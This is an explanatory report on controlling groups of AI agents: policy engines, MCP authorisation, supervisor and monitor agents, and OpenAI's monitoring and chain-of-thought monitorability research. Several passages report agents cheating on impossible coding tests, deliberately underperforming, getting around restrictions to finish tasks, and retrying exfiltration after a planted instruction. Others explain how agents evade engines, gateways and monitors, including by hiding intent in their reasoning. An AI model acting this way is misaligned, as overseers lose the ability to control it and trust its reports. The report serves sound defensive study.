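Suppose the preparer creates invoice 114 and messages a helper, which approves it. When the payment agent proposes to release the money, the engine follows the arrows back from the release to the approval, the message and the preparer. It denies the payment and returns a message that invoice 114 needs an independent approval. In the proper procedure, ordinary software detects the new record and sends its number to the approver. The only link to the preparer then runs through the invoice record, so the engine allows the payment.

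This rule can still allow bad approvals and reject honest ones. The preparer could write a misleading justification into the invoice, where the exemption covers it. The engine would also reject an honest approval if the two agents had earlier discussed something unrelated in the same conversation, because that discussion would still be in the approver's context. Starting each approval with a fresh context prevents these rejections. Even an independent approval may be poor if both agents run on the same model.

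### FORGE's test results

The most widely quoted result, a rise in compliance from 48% to 93% with the engine, comes from the abstract of the paper's earlier version. Palumbo and colleagues chose six airline and retail tasks that were likely to provoke violations and ran each task five times per model with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The percentages are task pass rates, 43 of 90 runs without the engine and 84 of 90 with it. None of the six failures with the engine was a policy violation; one type was leaving a passenger off a booking. The agents using the engine had no written policy in their prompts, so the test compared enforcing the policy with only stating it in the prompt.

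The later version tests more broadly, covering all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks with four runs per task and model, and it replaces Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This time every agent had the written policy in its prompt, and half the runs added the engine. Agents still attempted at least one action that the engine blocked in 68 of 600 airline runs and 131 of 1,368 retail runs, or roughly one run in ten.

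The table separates combinations of task and model in which the engine blocked something from those in which it never did. "All four" is the share of combinations that succeeded in every run.

| Combinations | Number | Success without engine | Success with engine | All four without engine | All four with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, action blocked | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% | 6.1% | 51.5% |
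| Airline, nothing blocked | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 72.6% | 71.8% |
| Retail, action blocked | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% | 48.6% | 66.7% |
| Retail, nothing blocked | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% | 78.1% | 76.7% |

Overall, success rose from about 75% to 82% in the airline tasks and from 86% to 87% in retail. These gains are much smaller than the earlier figures suggest, but more realistic for ordinary work. Success barely changed where the engine blocked nothing, so the improvement probably came from blocking actions. Agents still completed 76.5% of the airline runs and 82.4% of the retail runs in which the engine blocked an action.

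However, task success is a poor substitute for counting violations. Palumbo and colleagues audited the retail runs that did not use the engine and found 17 in which an agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity. Thirteen of those runs still received full marks.

These runs involve one agent and a simulated customer. The measured test with a group of agents uses MALADE, a system in which five kinds of agent assess whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome. Only one kind may query a US Food and Drug Administration database, and only after approval. Agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without the engine and none in 15 runs with it. MALADE gave the right answer in every run. The engine raised the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, mainly because blocked agents had to obtain approval and try again. The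 test shows that the engine can enforce a required step among several agents. It provides little evidence about the quality of approvals, because the engine instructed agents to call the approval tool repeatedly until it granted access.

### Duties and waivers

FORGE checks what led to an action, but many business rules create duties that arise afterwards. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, an engine for such rules that uses deontic logic, the logic of what is permitted, forbidden and required. The engine represents each tool call or message between agents as an actor, an action and a target. Its rules can be permissions, prohibitions, obligations or dispensations, which waive an obligation. Separate priority rules resolve conflicts between them.

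In the paper's main example, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment by itself. A permission overrides this prohibition if the agent presents an approval credential from the treasury authority named in the policy. The permitted payment then creates an obligation to file a report with the US financial crimes agency within 15 days, and a dispensation waives this obligation if the other party is legally exempt.

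AgenticRei can block the payment, but it can't force the agent to file the report. Instead, it adds the obligation to the payment result, records the deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it. An obligation is therefore a weaker control than a prohibition, but better than an untracked instruction in a prompt.

Rules can also refer to categories. A ban on reading protected health information applies automatically to genetic test results once the organisation's data model lists them as a subcategory. Joshi and colleagues argue that in simpler engines, whoever writes the rules has to list every type of record, and a new type has no protection until someone notices it.

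FORGE and AgenticRei suit different kinds of rules. FORGE can already require one step to happen before another, and Palumbo and colleagues list deadlines among its possible extensions. AgenticRei's stored rules contain no session history, so in the invoice example a developer would have to supply facts about who had influenced the approval.

There is also much less evidence for AgenticRei. Joshi and colleagues measured only its speed, and each decision took under 10 milliseconds on a single machine. Their prototype simulates the credential checks, and they did not test whether agents complete their tasks or fulfil their obligations under it.

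### Wrong and missing rules

FORGE's guarantee of zero violations applies only to rules someone has written for the engine. The τ²-bench policy in the agents' prompt also requires them to make one tool call at a time, but Palumbo and colleagues didn't write a rule for this. Without the engine, airline agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of the turns in which they used tools, compared with 34.0% with it.

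The usual reply is to deny by default, which blocks any action nobody thought to permit. This doesn't help when a rule permits an action but leaves out a necessary condition. For example, one FORGE rule checks that a message's destination comes from a trusted source. A message with an empty destination field would have passed, so the researchers added a second rule for it. In another FORGE example, an agent may share project data if a vice president's approval is on record. The rule looks for the word "approved" in the approval tool's output, which is safe only if the tool never returns "not approved".

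Default denial can also stop ordinary work. The payment rules that Joshi and colleagues publish include no rule permitting low-value payments, so alone they would prevent the agent from paying even a small bill without treasury approval.

Translating ordinary language into rules introduces further errors. For the earlier test, Palumbo and colleagues wrote their rules with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and checked them by hand. One rule refused any cancellation whose stated reason was an accidental booking. The later rules correctly allow such a cancellation if, for example, the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The researchers reported no false denials in the earlier test, but its cancellation tasks included only customers the agent should refuse, so it could not have revealed this mistake. The later airline rules still accept a customer's confirmation from anywhere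 in the conversation without tying it to a particular reservation, so a "yes" to one change could satisfy the rule for another.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest that compliance staff fill in tested templates instead of writing rules from scratch. They also recommend running each new policy in a mode that records what it would have blocked, and comparing the results with real runs before enforcing it. Trial runs are more likely than templates to expose a rule like the one on accidental bookings, provided the sample includes legitimate but unusual requests.

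Some policies depend on meaning and cannot be translated into purely formal rules. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate this with a personal assistant that they split into four agents, one for each circle of contacts. A manager asks whether Alex is free this week, and the first draft of the reply mentions doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch. A rule calls a language model to check whether the draft gives reasons for Alex's absence, and the engine blocks it. The agent then rewrites the reply from the rejected draft alone, without going back to the private records, and gives only the times. Because the checking model can make mistakes, this rule is not guaranteed to hold. Palumbo and colleagues leave open how often the model errs when someone deliberately manipulates it.

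### Actions the engine never receives

An engine can't block an action that doesn't pass through it. An agent that can write and run code might contact a service from its own script instead of using the monitored tool. FORGE partly addresses this by intercepting requests from common web libraries as well as tool calls. Kaptein and colleagues recommend restricting code execution or confining it to an isolated environment that the engine controls. They treat complete interception as an assumption about how developers built the system, one that the engine can't prove.

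An engine that intercepts every action can also have an incomplete history. Palumbo and colleagues warn that some agent software starts background tasks whose messages FORGE doesn't capture. The engine may then evaluate actions using a graph with missing arrows. In the invoice example, if FORGE failed to record a message, the helper's approval would look independent.

If the policy engine stops working, the system has to either halt the agents or let them act unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues argue for halting them wherever regulation requires a guarantee that actions are checked, and AgenticRei likewise denies the action after any internal error or timeout. The drawback is that a failure in one component stops all the agents' work.

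### When a blocked agent tries another route

A blocked agent often tries again. In one FORGE test, an agent that had read a planted instruction tried nine times over five runs to email secret files to an outside address. The engine blocked every attempt because the rule compared the recipient's clearance with the agent's and ignored the wording of the message. Rules based on an action's effect are harder to evade than rules that name a tool, but developers still have to identify every tool that can produce that effect.

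An agent might also stay under a limit on single actions by taking many small steps, which rules about totals are meant to prevent. In the coding example, Palumbo and colleagues block further edits once an agent has changed more than 1,000 lines without a passing security scan.

Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't plan around the engine, though they call this assumption fragile. In the Google DeepMind run, mathematics agents shared an exploit against their evaluation system, which suggests that the assumption is already unsafe for some groups of agents. Kaptein and colleagues propose simulating an agent's likely next steps before allowing the current one. Nobody has yet shown how to do this without relying on a model's predictions, and that reliance would make the engine's decisions less reproducible.

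Telling an agent why an action was denied helps it finish the task properly if it made a mistake, but also shows it where the limit lies if it is looking for a gap. FORGE returns the reason and lets the agent continue, while Kaptein and colleagues' block ends the task and alerts a person. A company could use both, letting an agent try again if it skipped a required step and stopping it immediately if it keeps attempting something forbidden.

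## Policy enforcement in the protocols that connect agents

A policy engine can evaluate an action using only the information it receives. When an agent calls another company's software, most of that information arrives through a shared protocol, which defines the format of a request and the proof of identity sent with it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools. The agent's software, called a client, sends requests to a server that offers tools such as a stock search or an order form. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, connects agents to each other, so one agent can give another a whole task in plain language and receive the result.

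An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its address, its skills and the kinds of credential it accepts. The card describes how to log in, but the company that runs the agent decides what a caller may ask for after that. MCP has more detailed rules on access, though many of them are optional.

### What MCP requires

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026. It distinguishes what developers must do from what they should do, and a "should" allows exceptions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. A server that offers it over the web should follow rules based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. Most of these rules don't apply to servers that run on the same machine as the agent, which should take their credentials from that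 machine.

| Matter | Required where the OAuth rules apply | Recommended or optional | Left to the implementer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The client obtains an ID before it asks for access | The client gives its name in each request | How to tell apart agents that share a client |
| Authorisation | Every request carries a token, and the server checks that the token was issued for it | Using authorisation at all; asking for the narrowest access | Which actions need which permission |
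| Consent | No particular form of approval for tool calls | A person who can deny any tool call | Which calls to show the person, and how |
| Logging | No audit trail | A common format for trace identifiers | What to record and how long to keep it |

The client's name is weak evidence of identity because the client supplies it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) marks MCP's logging feature for removal and directs developers to general-purpose logging tools. MCP's rules for tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but they don't specify how to ask for consent.

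A token is better evidence of identity than a name, but it identifies a client and usually a user, rather than an individual agent. If the agents that prepare and approve invoices share one client and one token, the server can't distinguish their requests, so it can't enforce a rule that different agents must do the two jobs. A company can avoid this by giving each agent its own credentials, but MCP's authorisation rules don't require this.

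### One request between two companies

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent orders 200 boxes of gloves through a supplier's MCP server, and both companies follow the OAuth rules.

1. **Discovery.** The agent's client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a file, usually with the permission the client needs, here "create orders". The file names the authorisation server, which issues tokens for the supplier. The client records that server's identity.
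2. **Proof of identity.** The client gives its ID. The recommended form is a web address, from which the authorisation server fetches a description of the client. A hospital employee then logs in through a browser and approves the access.
3. **Token.** The authorisation server returns a code through the browser. If the reply names its sender, the client must compare the name with the one it recorded and stop if they differ. Otherwise it exchanges the code for a token and specifies that the token is for the supplier's ordering server.
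4. **Delegated authority.** The token now stands for the employee's permission for this client to create orders at this server.
5. **Call.** The client sends the order with the token. The server checks that the token is valid, was issued for this server and covers the action.
6. **Reply.** The server returns a confirmation, an error or a request for more information. It might, for example, ask the hospital to accept a higher price, in which case the client repeats the original call with the answer attached.

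Without the comparison in step 3, a client that deals with many companies could send one company's code to another's authorisation server. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, says that such relationships must be identified and validated explicitly.

A supplier can use the protocol to ask for consent, as with the price question in step 6. The database company Supabase plans to use the same exchange to confirm the cost of a new project or to confirm a query that would delete data, according to the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026). But the client returns the answer, so the supplier depends on the hospital's software to put the question to a person.

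Suppose the supplier's server has to book a courier. It can't forward the hospital's token, because MCP servers must not accept or pass on tokens meant for anyone else, so the supplier has to obtain its own token from the courier. This keeps a dishonest or compromised company from reusing the hospital's authority elsewhere. However, the courier has no proof that anyone at the hospital approved the booking unless the companies agree on some further record.

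According to Surapani and colleagues, few documented deployments can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards.

If the supplier ran an A2A agent, the hospital's agent would send it the job as a message. The supplier's agent would then choose its own tool calls inside the supplier's systems. The hospital could authorise the job but could not check those calls.

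### How a client's authority grows

MCP recommends that a client start with little access and request more when it needs it. If the purchasing agent tries to cancel an order without permission, the server should refuse and specify which permission is missing. The client then requests a new token that combines that permission with all those it requested before. An agent that has searched the stock, placed an order and cancelled it therefore ends up with a token that permits all three actions, though each call needed permission for only one.

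The rule spares users from approving the same access repeatedly, but makes it harder to limit an agent's permissions to what its current step needs. A client may also start with more permissions than it needs. If the server's first refusal doesn't specify a permission, the client should request every permission on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but if a developer lists every permission, clients will receive broad tokens.

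### What a gateway can check

A gateway is software that sits between a company's agents and the servers they call, and it can run a policy engine on all the traffic between them. The hospital might put one on its outgoing requests, and the supplier might put another on its incoming ones. Cisco and Microsoft already offer controls of this general kind.

The July revision made gateways simpler to build. Gateways previously needed deep packet inspection, which means opening each request to read its contents, according to the announcement of the revision's draft (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Web requests must now carry their type and the tool's name in headers, which software can read without opening the body. The hospital's gateway could let any agent search the stock but allow only the purchasing agent to place orders, if it can tell that agent from the others. Servers can also have selected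 arguments copied into headers, so a gateway could limit the value of an order.

A gateway that reads only the headers relies on their accuracy. Akamai, which sells web security, lists mismatches between header and body among the flaws that could defeat security controls, according to SecurityWeek. MCP defines an error for a mismatch, so a server that compares the two can refuse the request. A cautious company would have its gateway read the body as well, despite the extra work.

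Other actions never reach the gateway:

- A tool on the agent's own machine may exchange data with it directly, without a web request.
- The supplier's call to the courier passes through the supplier's network, so the hospital's gateway has no record of it.
- An employee may connect an agent to a server without telling anyone. The Agentic AI Foundation says developers at many companies had attached a dozen servers to their coding agents before the staff responsible for infrastructure could ask about them.

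A request that passes through the gateway may not show why the agent made it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two records that an authorisation decision should combine: who gave authority to whom, and where the information behind the action came from. A token belongs to the first record. If another hospital agent misreports the stock and the purchasing agent orders 2,000 boxes instead of 200, the token, tool and permission are all correct, so the order goes through unless someone has set a limit below 2,000. A gateway could catch more if it also tracked influence between agents, as FORGE does, but tracking it beyond the company would require the supplier to share its agents' histories.

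A2A messages are harder to check than tool calls. AgenticRei, the engine from Joshi and colleagues, is designed to apply the same rules to both. It could enforce a rule about which agents may delegate purchasing to which others. It would be less useful for a message such as "sort out the glove shortage", because the receiving agent still has to decide whether that means ordering, borrowing or rationing. The prototype's connection to A2A is unfinished, so its results don't show how well it enforces rules between real agents.

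### Checking at connection and at every call

A system can check an agent's authority only when the agent connects, or at every call. Suppose the hospital employee approves access at 9:00, the token lasts an hour, and the hospital withdraws the employee's right to place orders at 9:10. If the supplier checks only at connection, the agent can go on ordering until it disconnects. If the supplier checks the token at every call, the agent can probably order until 10:00, because the token is still valid unless someone revokes it. If the supplier makes a fresh decision at every call using current information, it can refuse an order at 9:11.

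*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends that a central decision point verify both identity and authorisation for each request. It warns that if a system evaluates permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. The guidance is a joint publication of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

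The guidance gives an example of this problem. An agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another vendor, gives it broad access at startup and doesn't review its privileges properly. An attacker then takes over the component. Because the agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking every call would help only if the rules were narrower than the access granted at startup and refused those functions.

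MCP's July revision partly matches the agencies' advice. In earlier versions, an initial exchange opened a session, and later requests carried the session's ID. Now each request is self-contained, and a server that uses the OAuth rules must check a token every time. However, MCP doesn't require a new policy decision for each check.

The agencies also ask for stronger proof of identity than MCP requires. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use a stolen token until it expires or someone revokes it. The agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, that agents and services prove their identities to each other on every connection, and that agents provide fresh proof for each privileged call. They also tell companies to keep a registry of trusted agents, refuse any agent that isn't on it, and regularly compare the registry with the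 agents actually running.

Removing sessions gives server developers more to check. A supplier that needs to remember a half-finished order now gives the agent a reference, or handle, to send back with its next call. The supplier has to confirm each time that the caller may use that handle, or one customer's agent could change another's order. The MCP project prefers this arrangement because the handle is visible to the model, which can pass it between tools. Akamai argues that it shifts security decisions from the protocol to the people who build and run servers, and warns of hijacked workflows and access to other customers' data. Both can be right, since the system is simpler when developers are careful but gives them more ways to make a mistake.

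In the joint guidance, the agencies support their advice with invented scenarios and no measured results. They acknowledge that methods for evaluating agent security are still developing and may miss critical problems. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which suggests that they don't think per-call checks are enough to make riskier uses safe.

### One organisation, a federation and an open environment

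How many of these checks a company can impose depends on who else is involved. In their August 2026 report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers according to the minimum shared governance that the agents' owners can assume.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If the hospital owns the purchasing, stock and payment agents, it can give each a separate identity, send their web requests through one gateway and withdraw access for all of them at once. Its decision point can check the staff directory directly, so at 9:11 it can detect that the employee lost the right to order at 9:10. The hospital may still write bad rules or leave a tool outside the gateway, but it has the authority to correct both.

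Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The hospital might join a purchasing exchange with other hospitals and their suppliers. It still controls its own agents and gateway, but it can't inspect a supplier's agents or make the supplier check authority at every call unless the exchange's rules allow it. Even if the supplier does check, its decision will be wrong if nobody has told it that the employee lost the right. The members also have to agree on whose credentials count. Joshi and colleagues point out that OAuth can establish who an agent is and whom it acts for, but doesn't express which authority a policy should trust for a particular action.

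Reid and colleagues say that federations bring new failures from misaligned incentives. A supplier's agent could pass every identity check and still steer a hospital towards needlessly expensive gloves. The hospital would count that as a failure but the supplier might not, so checking the agent's authority alone wouldn't settle whether it had failed.

In an open environment, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. The hospital's agent might find an unknown supplier through its agent card. The card could help it connect, but it wouldn't show whether the supplier logs its agents' actions or limits their permissions, and no operator of the environment could force the supplier to change. Any governance comes from many separate bodies, and Reid and colleagues expect failures to appear across whole populations of agents. The hospital can still restrict its own agent. For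 instance, it could let the agent compare prices anywhere but place orders only with suppliers the hospital has approved, though it would then miss some good offers.

An organisation can have systems in more than one tier, and one new connection can move a system to a different tier. The hospital's internal purchasing system was under singular governance until its agent placed an order with the supplier. An organisation therefore needs to review its controls when it adds a connection, even if none of its own agents has changed.

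### How well deployed systems comply

MCP is widely used. According to its July announcement, the main software kits are downloaded almost half a billion times a month. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. Neither figure shows how many servers check a token.

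The evidence on compliance is much thinner. A guide on baeseokjae, a developer's blog, reports that 8.5% of MCP servers use the current OAuth standard. This figure deserves little weight, because the guide also calls OAuth mandatory for remote servers when the specification makes it optional. Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret, because a server without OAuth might be open to anyone, use another kind of credential, or run only on its owner's machine. Surapani and colleagues also cite research by Bühler and colleagues, who found that MCP servers often run with broad access to the host computer. That finding may be more useful to an owner worried about what agents might destroy, since a correct token doesn't limit what a server can reach once it is running.

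Neither the MCP documents nor the joint guidance reports outcomes, such as violation rates with and without protocol-level checks. FORGE prevented unapproved database queries in a test with a group of agents, but they all worked inside one system. That result supports checking each call, but it doesn't show whether tokens, agent cards and gateways would stop agents from different companies acting outside their owners' purposes. A test of that would need to include stolen credentials and authorised but mistaken requests, like the order for 2,000 boxes, and to count the legitimate orders that the checks blocked.

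## Supervisor and monitor agents

Permission checks alone could not catch the hospital's mistaken order for 2,000 boxes of gloves. A person or a model has to read the agents' work and judge whether it makes sense. Developers often use a model for this, either as a supervisor or as a monitor.

A supervisor agent assigns work to the other agents on its team, checks each result and can send it back before the next agent uses it. In the hospital, it might compare the order with last month's consumption and have the stock agent recount. A monitor agent watches what the other agents do, and sometimes reads their reasoning, but does none of the task itself. It flags violations, such as an agent opening patient files it doesn't need.

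Monitors and supervisors tend to miss different problems. A monitor could easily pass the glove order, because no agent broke a rule and the purchasing agent's reasoning would not look suspicious. A supervisor could accept a correct order from an agent that had read patient files while preparing it.

Agents rarely check each other's claims unprompted, so a developer who wants these checks has to make them a fixed step.

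### Checking before and after an action

Checking each action before it runs can prevent harmful ones, but it delays every action. Checking afterwards avoids that delay, though how much harm it can still prevent depends on the action.

| Action | Check before execution | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering 2,000 boxes | Refuses the order | Can cancel it if the supplier hasn't shipped |
| Editing a shared stock record | Refuses the edit | Can restore the record, but other agents may have used the wrong figure |
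| Emailing patient data outside the hospital | Refuses the email | Can stop further emails, but the data has left |
| Deleting the only copy of a database | Refuses the deletion | Can stop further deletions |

A supervisor usually checks an agent's result at the handoff, after the agent has made its tool calls and before the next agent uses the result. If the purchasing agent reports that it has ordered 2,000 boxes, the supervisor can reject the report, but the order already exists. To prevent the purchase, the developer has to limit the purchasing agent to proposing orders and have separate software place them once the supervisor agrees. A reasonable compromise is to check irreversible actions before they run and review the rest afterwards.

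### How many errors supervisors correct

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tracked errors through a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question with access to that answer, and a critic reviewed or revised the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in these roles, each on 673 multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and standardised exams. Every question had a known answer, so Barrak could record whether each agent corrected a wrong answer, changed a correct answer to a wrong one, or left the answer unchanged.

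The later agents repaired relatively little. Repair rates ranged from 1.3% to 10.0% depending on the model and role, and harm rates from 0.25% to 1.9%. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all answers or only of those that could be repaired or harmed, so the table gives totals calculated from Barrak's published results. Its last figure is a range because Barrak gives two accuracies for one combination.

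| Planner | Runs | Planner's answer wrong | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,346 | 403 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2,019 | 308 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,019 | 190 | 190–199 |

Overall, the executor and critic reduced wrong answers by about a quarter. They helped most when the planner was weak and made no net difference when the strongest model did the planning.

The reviewers' ability also mattered. With GPT-4o in all three roles, 155 of the 673 final answers were wrong. With Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, 80 were wrong. Gemini answering alone got only 65 wrong, so seeing two other models' answers may have made it do worse as a critic, though the difference is small and the prompts weren't identical. Three copies of Gemini in a chain got 60 wrong, five fewer than Gemini alone, but used three times as many model calls.

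Barrak's result depends on an answer key that a supervisor in real use doesn't have, and multiple-choice questions leave out most of what can go wrong in a long task. The models are also old. The chains Barrak tested cost two to three times as much as a single model, and in the heavier settings the median response time rose from about 2 seconds to between 20 and 25.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied longer tasks, including web browsing, software repair and financial analysis. They compared single agents with groups organised in four ways, across 260 configurations, keeping the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same. In the independent arrangement, agents work separately and software combines their outputs. In the centralised arrangement, a lead agent coordinates the others and checks their work before combining it.

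Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in the independent groups and 4.4 in the centralised ones. These figures are often cited as evidence for supervision, and they do favour it, but errors still multiplied under a lead agent. The lead agent also divides the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. There appears to be no independent replication, so the exact factors deserve less confidence than the direction of the difference.

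A lead agent also uses computing budget that the workers could have spent on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that centrally coordinated agents performed 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team performed 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. A supervisor may therefore reduce a team's errors and still leave the team performing worse than one agent working alone.

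### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI has published more detail than most companies about how it monitors its own agents. In March 2026 it described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use, powered by GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time. After an agent acted, the monitor reviewed everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

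The monitor found agents trying to upload files to the public internet or get around restrictions, mostly to finish their tasks. OpenAI said it had found no sabotage or scheming. Its researchers described the usual problem as an obsession with completing the task, which can defeat an owner's purpose even when the agent has no hostile aim.

By August, OpenAI had replaced this with a system of several stages, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes:

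1. Small classifiers inspect the agent model's internal activity each time it generates a token, which is a word or part of one.
2. If a classifier detects a possible problem, it passes the case to an automated investigator, and from there to more thorough investigators that use more computing power.
3. The investigators examine the tool calls, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
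4. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. A likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

The stages limit how much compute monitoring uses. Classifiers that reuse the model's internal activity need little enough compute to run on every token, while running a capable investigator on everything would take a great deal.

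The 30-minute target is fast for a security team, but an agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds makes 180 calls in that time, and 50 such agents make 9,000. The target also covers only the time after the system has flagged a concern, and the teams may take another half hour to decide. The system can therefore stop a long attack or limit its spread, but it can't reliably prevent an individual harmful action. OpenAI combines it with isolated environments and network restrictions, which work without an alert.

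OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computing power models use to produce output), though the figure varies considerably between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored a tenth of its inference compute, monitoring would add 2% to the total.

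These accounts describe how the system reads one run in full, but not how it connects the runs of different agents. That connection matters for violations that agents commit jointly. In the renewal task, one agent passes a customer's payment history to another, which emails it outside the company. A monitor that read each run separately might find nothing wrong in the first and be unable to tell where the data in the second came from.

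### Reading reasoning as well as actions

Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read this reasoning, the agent's actions, or both. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared these three options in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Their action-only monitor received the tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer. A second monitor received only the reasoning, and a third received everything.

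To score a monitor, the researchers needed to know what the agent had really done, and they used three kinds of test to find out:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the agent's instructions and measure whether its behaviour changes. In one, the researchers told an agent that it would not be deployed if it displayed advanced cybersecurity knowledge. If it then gave more wrong answers, the monitor had to find evidence that the warning was the reason.
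- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a particular theorem. If the agent answers correctly, the monitor has to find signs of one of those solutions.
- **Outcome tests** use situations where the result reveals the behaviour. If a coding task is impossible and the agent's code still passes the tests, the agent must have cheated.

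The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1.

GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, had middling results when it read only an agent's actions, did significantly better when it read only the reasoning, and generally did best when it read everything. In one of the impossible coding tasks, for example, an agent wrote in its reasoning that its planned change was arguably cheating. An action-only monitor would have had to infer this from the code. Agents that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor, so Guan and colleagues suggest that a company could use a smaller model that reasons for longer. This agent would be easier to monitor and only slightly less capable, but it would need more computation.

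*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) corrects part of the researchers' earlier method. An intervention can appear to change an agent's behaviour by chance, and the monitor's score then drops because it failed to explain an effect that doesn't exist. The corrected method uses one part of the data to decide whether the effect is real and another to score the monitor. In a test of whether agents deliberately underperform, an apparent decline during one training run turned out to come from such false effects. The correction applies only to the intervention tests and doesn't reverse the finding that reasoning helps.

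*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) provides some support from different models, which pass data through the same layers several times. Action-only monitors again did much worse than those that could read the reasoning, and for one small model they got worse on some tasks as the number of loops increased. In several examples, the final answer became shorter and stopped mentioning the cue that had influenced it, while the reasoning still mentioned it. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and do not treat them as evidence of deliberate concealment.

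The advantage of reading a model's reasoning may not last. The Next Web cites earlier OpenAI research in which monitoring reasoning failed to eliminate misbehaviour and could cause a model to hide its intent. If a company penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving the same way. OpenAI therefore aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on the reasoning, according to Guan and colleagues.

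*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that companies compare monitors with and without access to reasoning. If the gap between their scores shrinks, either the reasoning has become less informative or action-only monitoring has improved. Only the first would be bad news, so a company should publish both scores as well as the gap.

In a group of agents, a monitor often can't get access to all of the agents' reasoning. The hospital can't read the reasoning of a supplier's agent, and a company that rents a model from a developer may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning or none at all. They have to rely on monitoring actions, which performed worst in OpenAI's tests. Reading the reasoning also helps less when an agent makes an honest mistake. The agent that ordered 2,000 boxes would have reasoned correctly from a wrong stock figure, and a monitor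 would need the true figure to notice the error.

### How much of the traffic a monitor reads

A monitor can only catch violations in the activity it receives, so coverage, the share of activity that reaches the monitor, has to be measured separately from accuracy. If a monitor receives 75% of activity and catches 90% of the violations in it, it catches 67.5% of all violations, assuming they are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. They may well be more common in unmonitored activity, which often comes from unusual setups that nobody has connected to the standard controls.

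OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from custom or local setups. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of certain internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

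| | OpenAI's figure | METR's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| Traffic | Internal coding traffic | Internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 |
| What counts | Traffic that OpenAI monitored | Traffic that was eligible for monitoring |
| Result | 99.9% | About 75% to 94% |

Both estimates could therefore be correct. Agents do more than write code, and METR counted only models more capable than the one OpenAI was using as its monitor in March. OpenAI wrote in August that it had not applied its earlier monitoring to all training runs and other uses of models with tools. The March figure would still have badly misled a reader who took it as the coverage of all OpenAI's agents.

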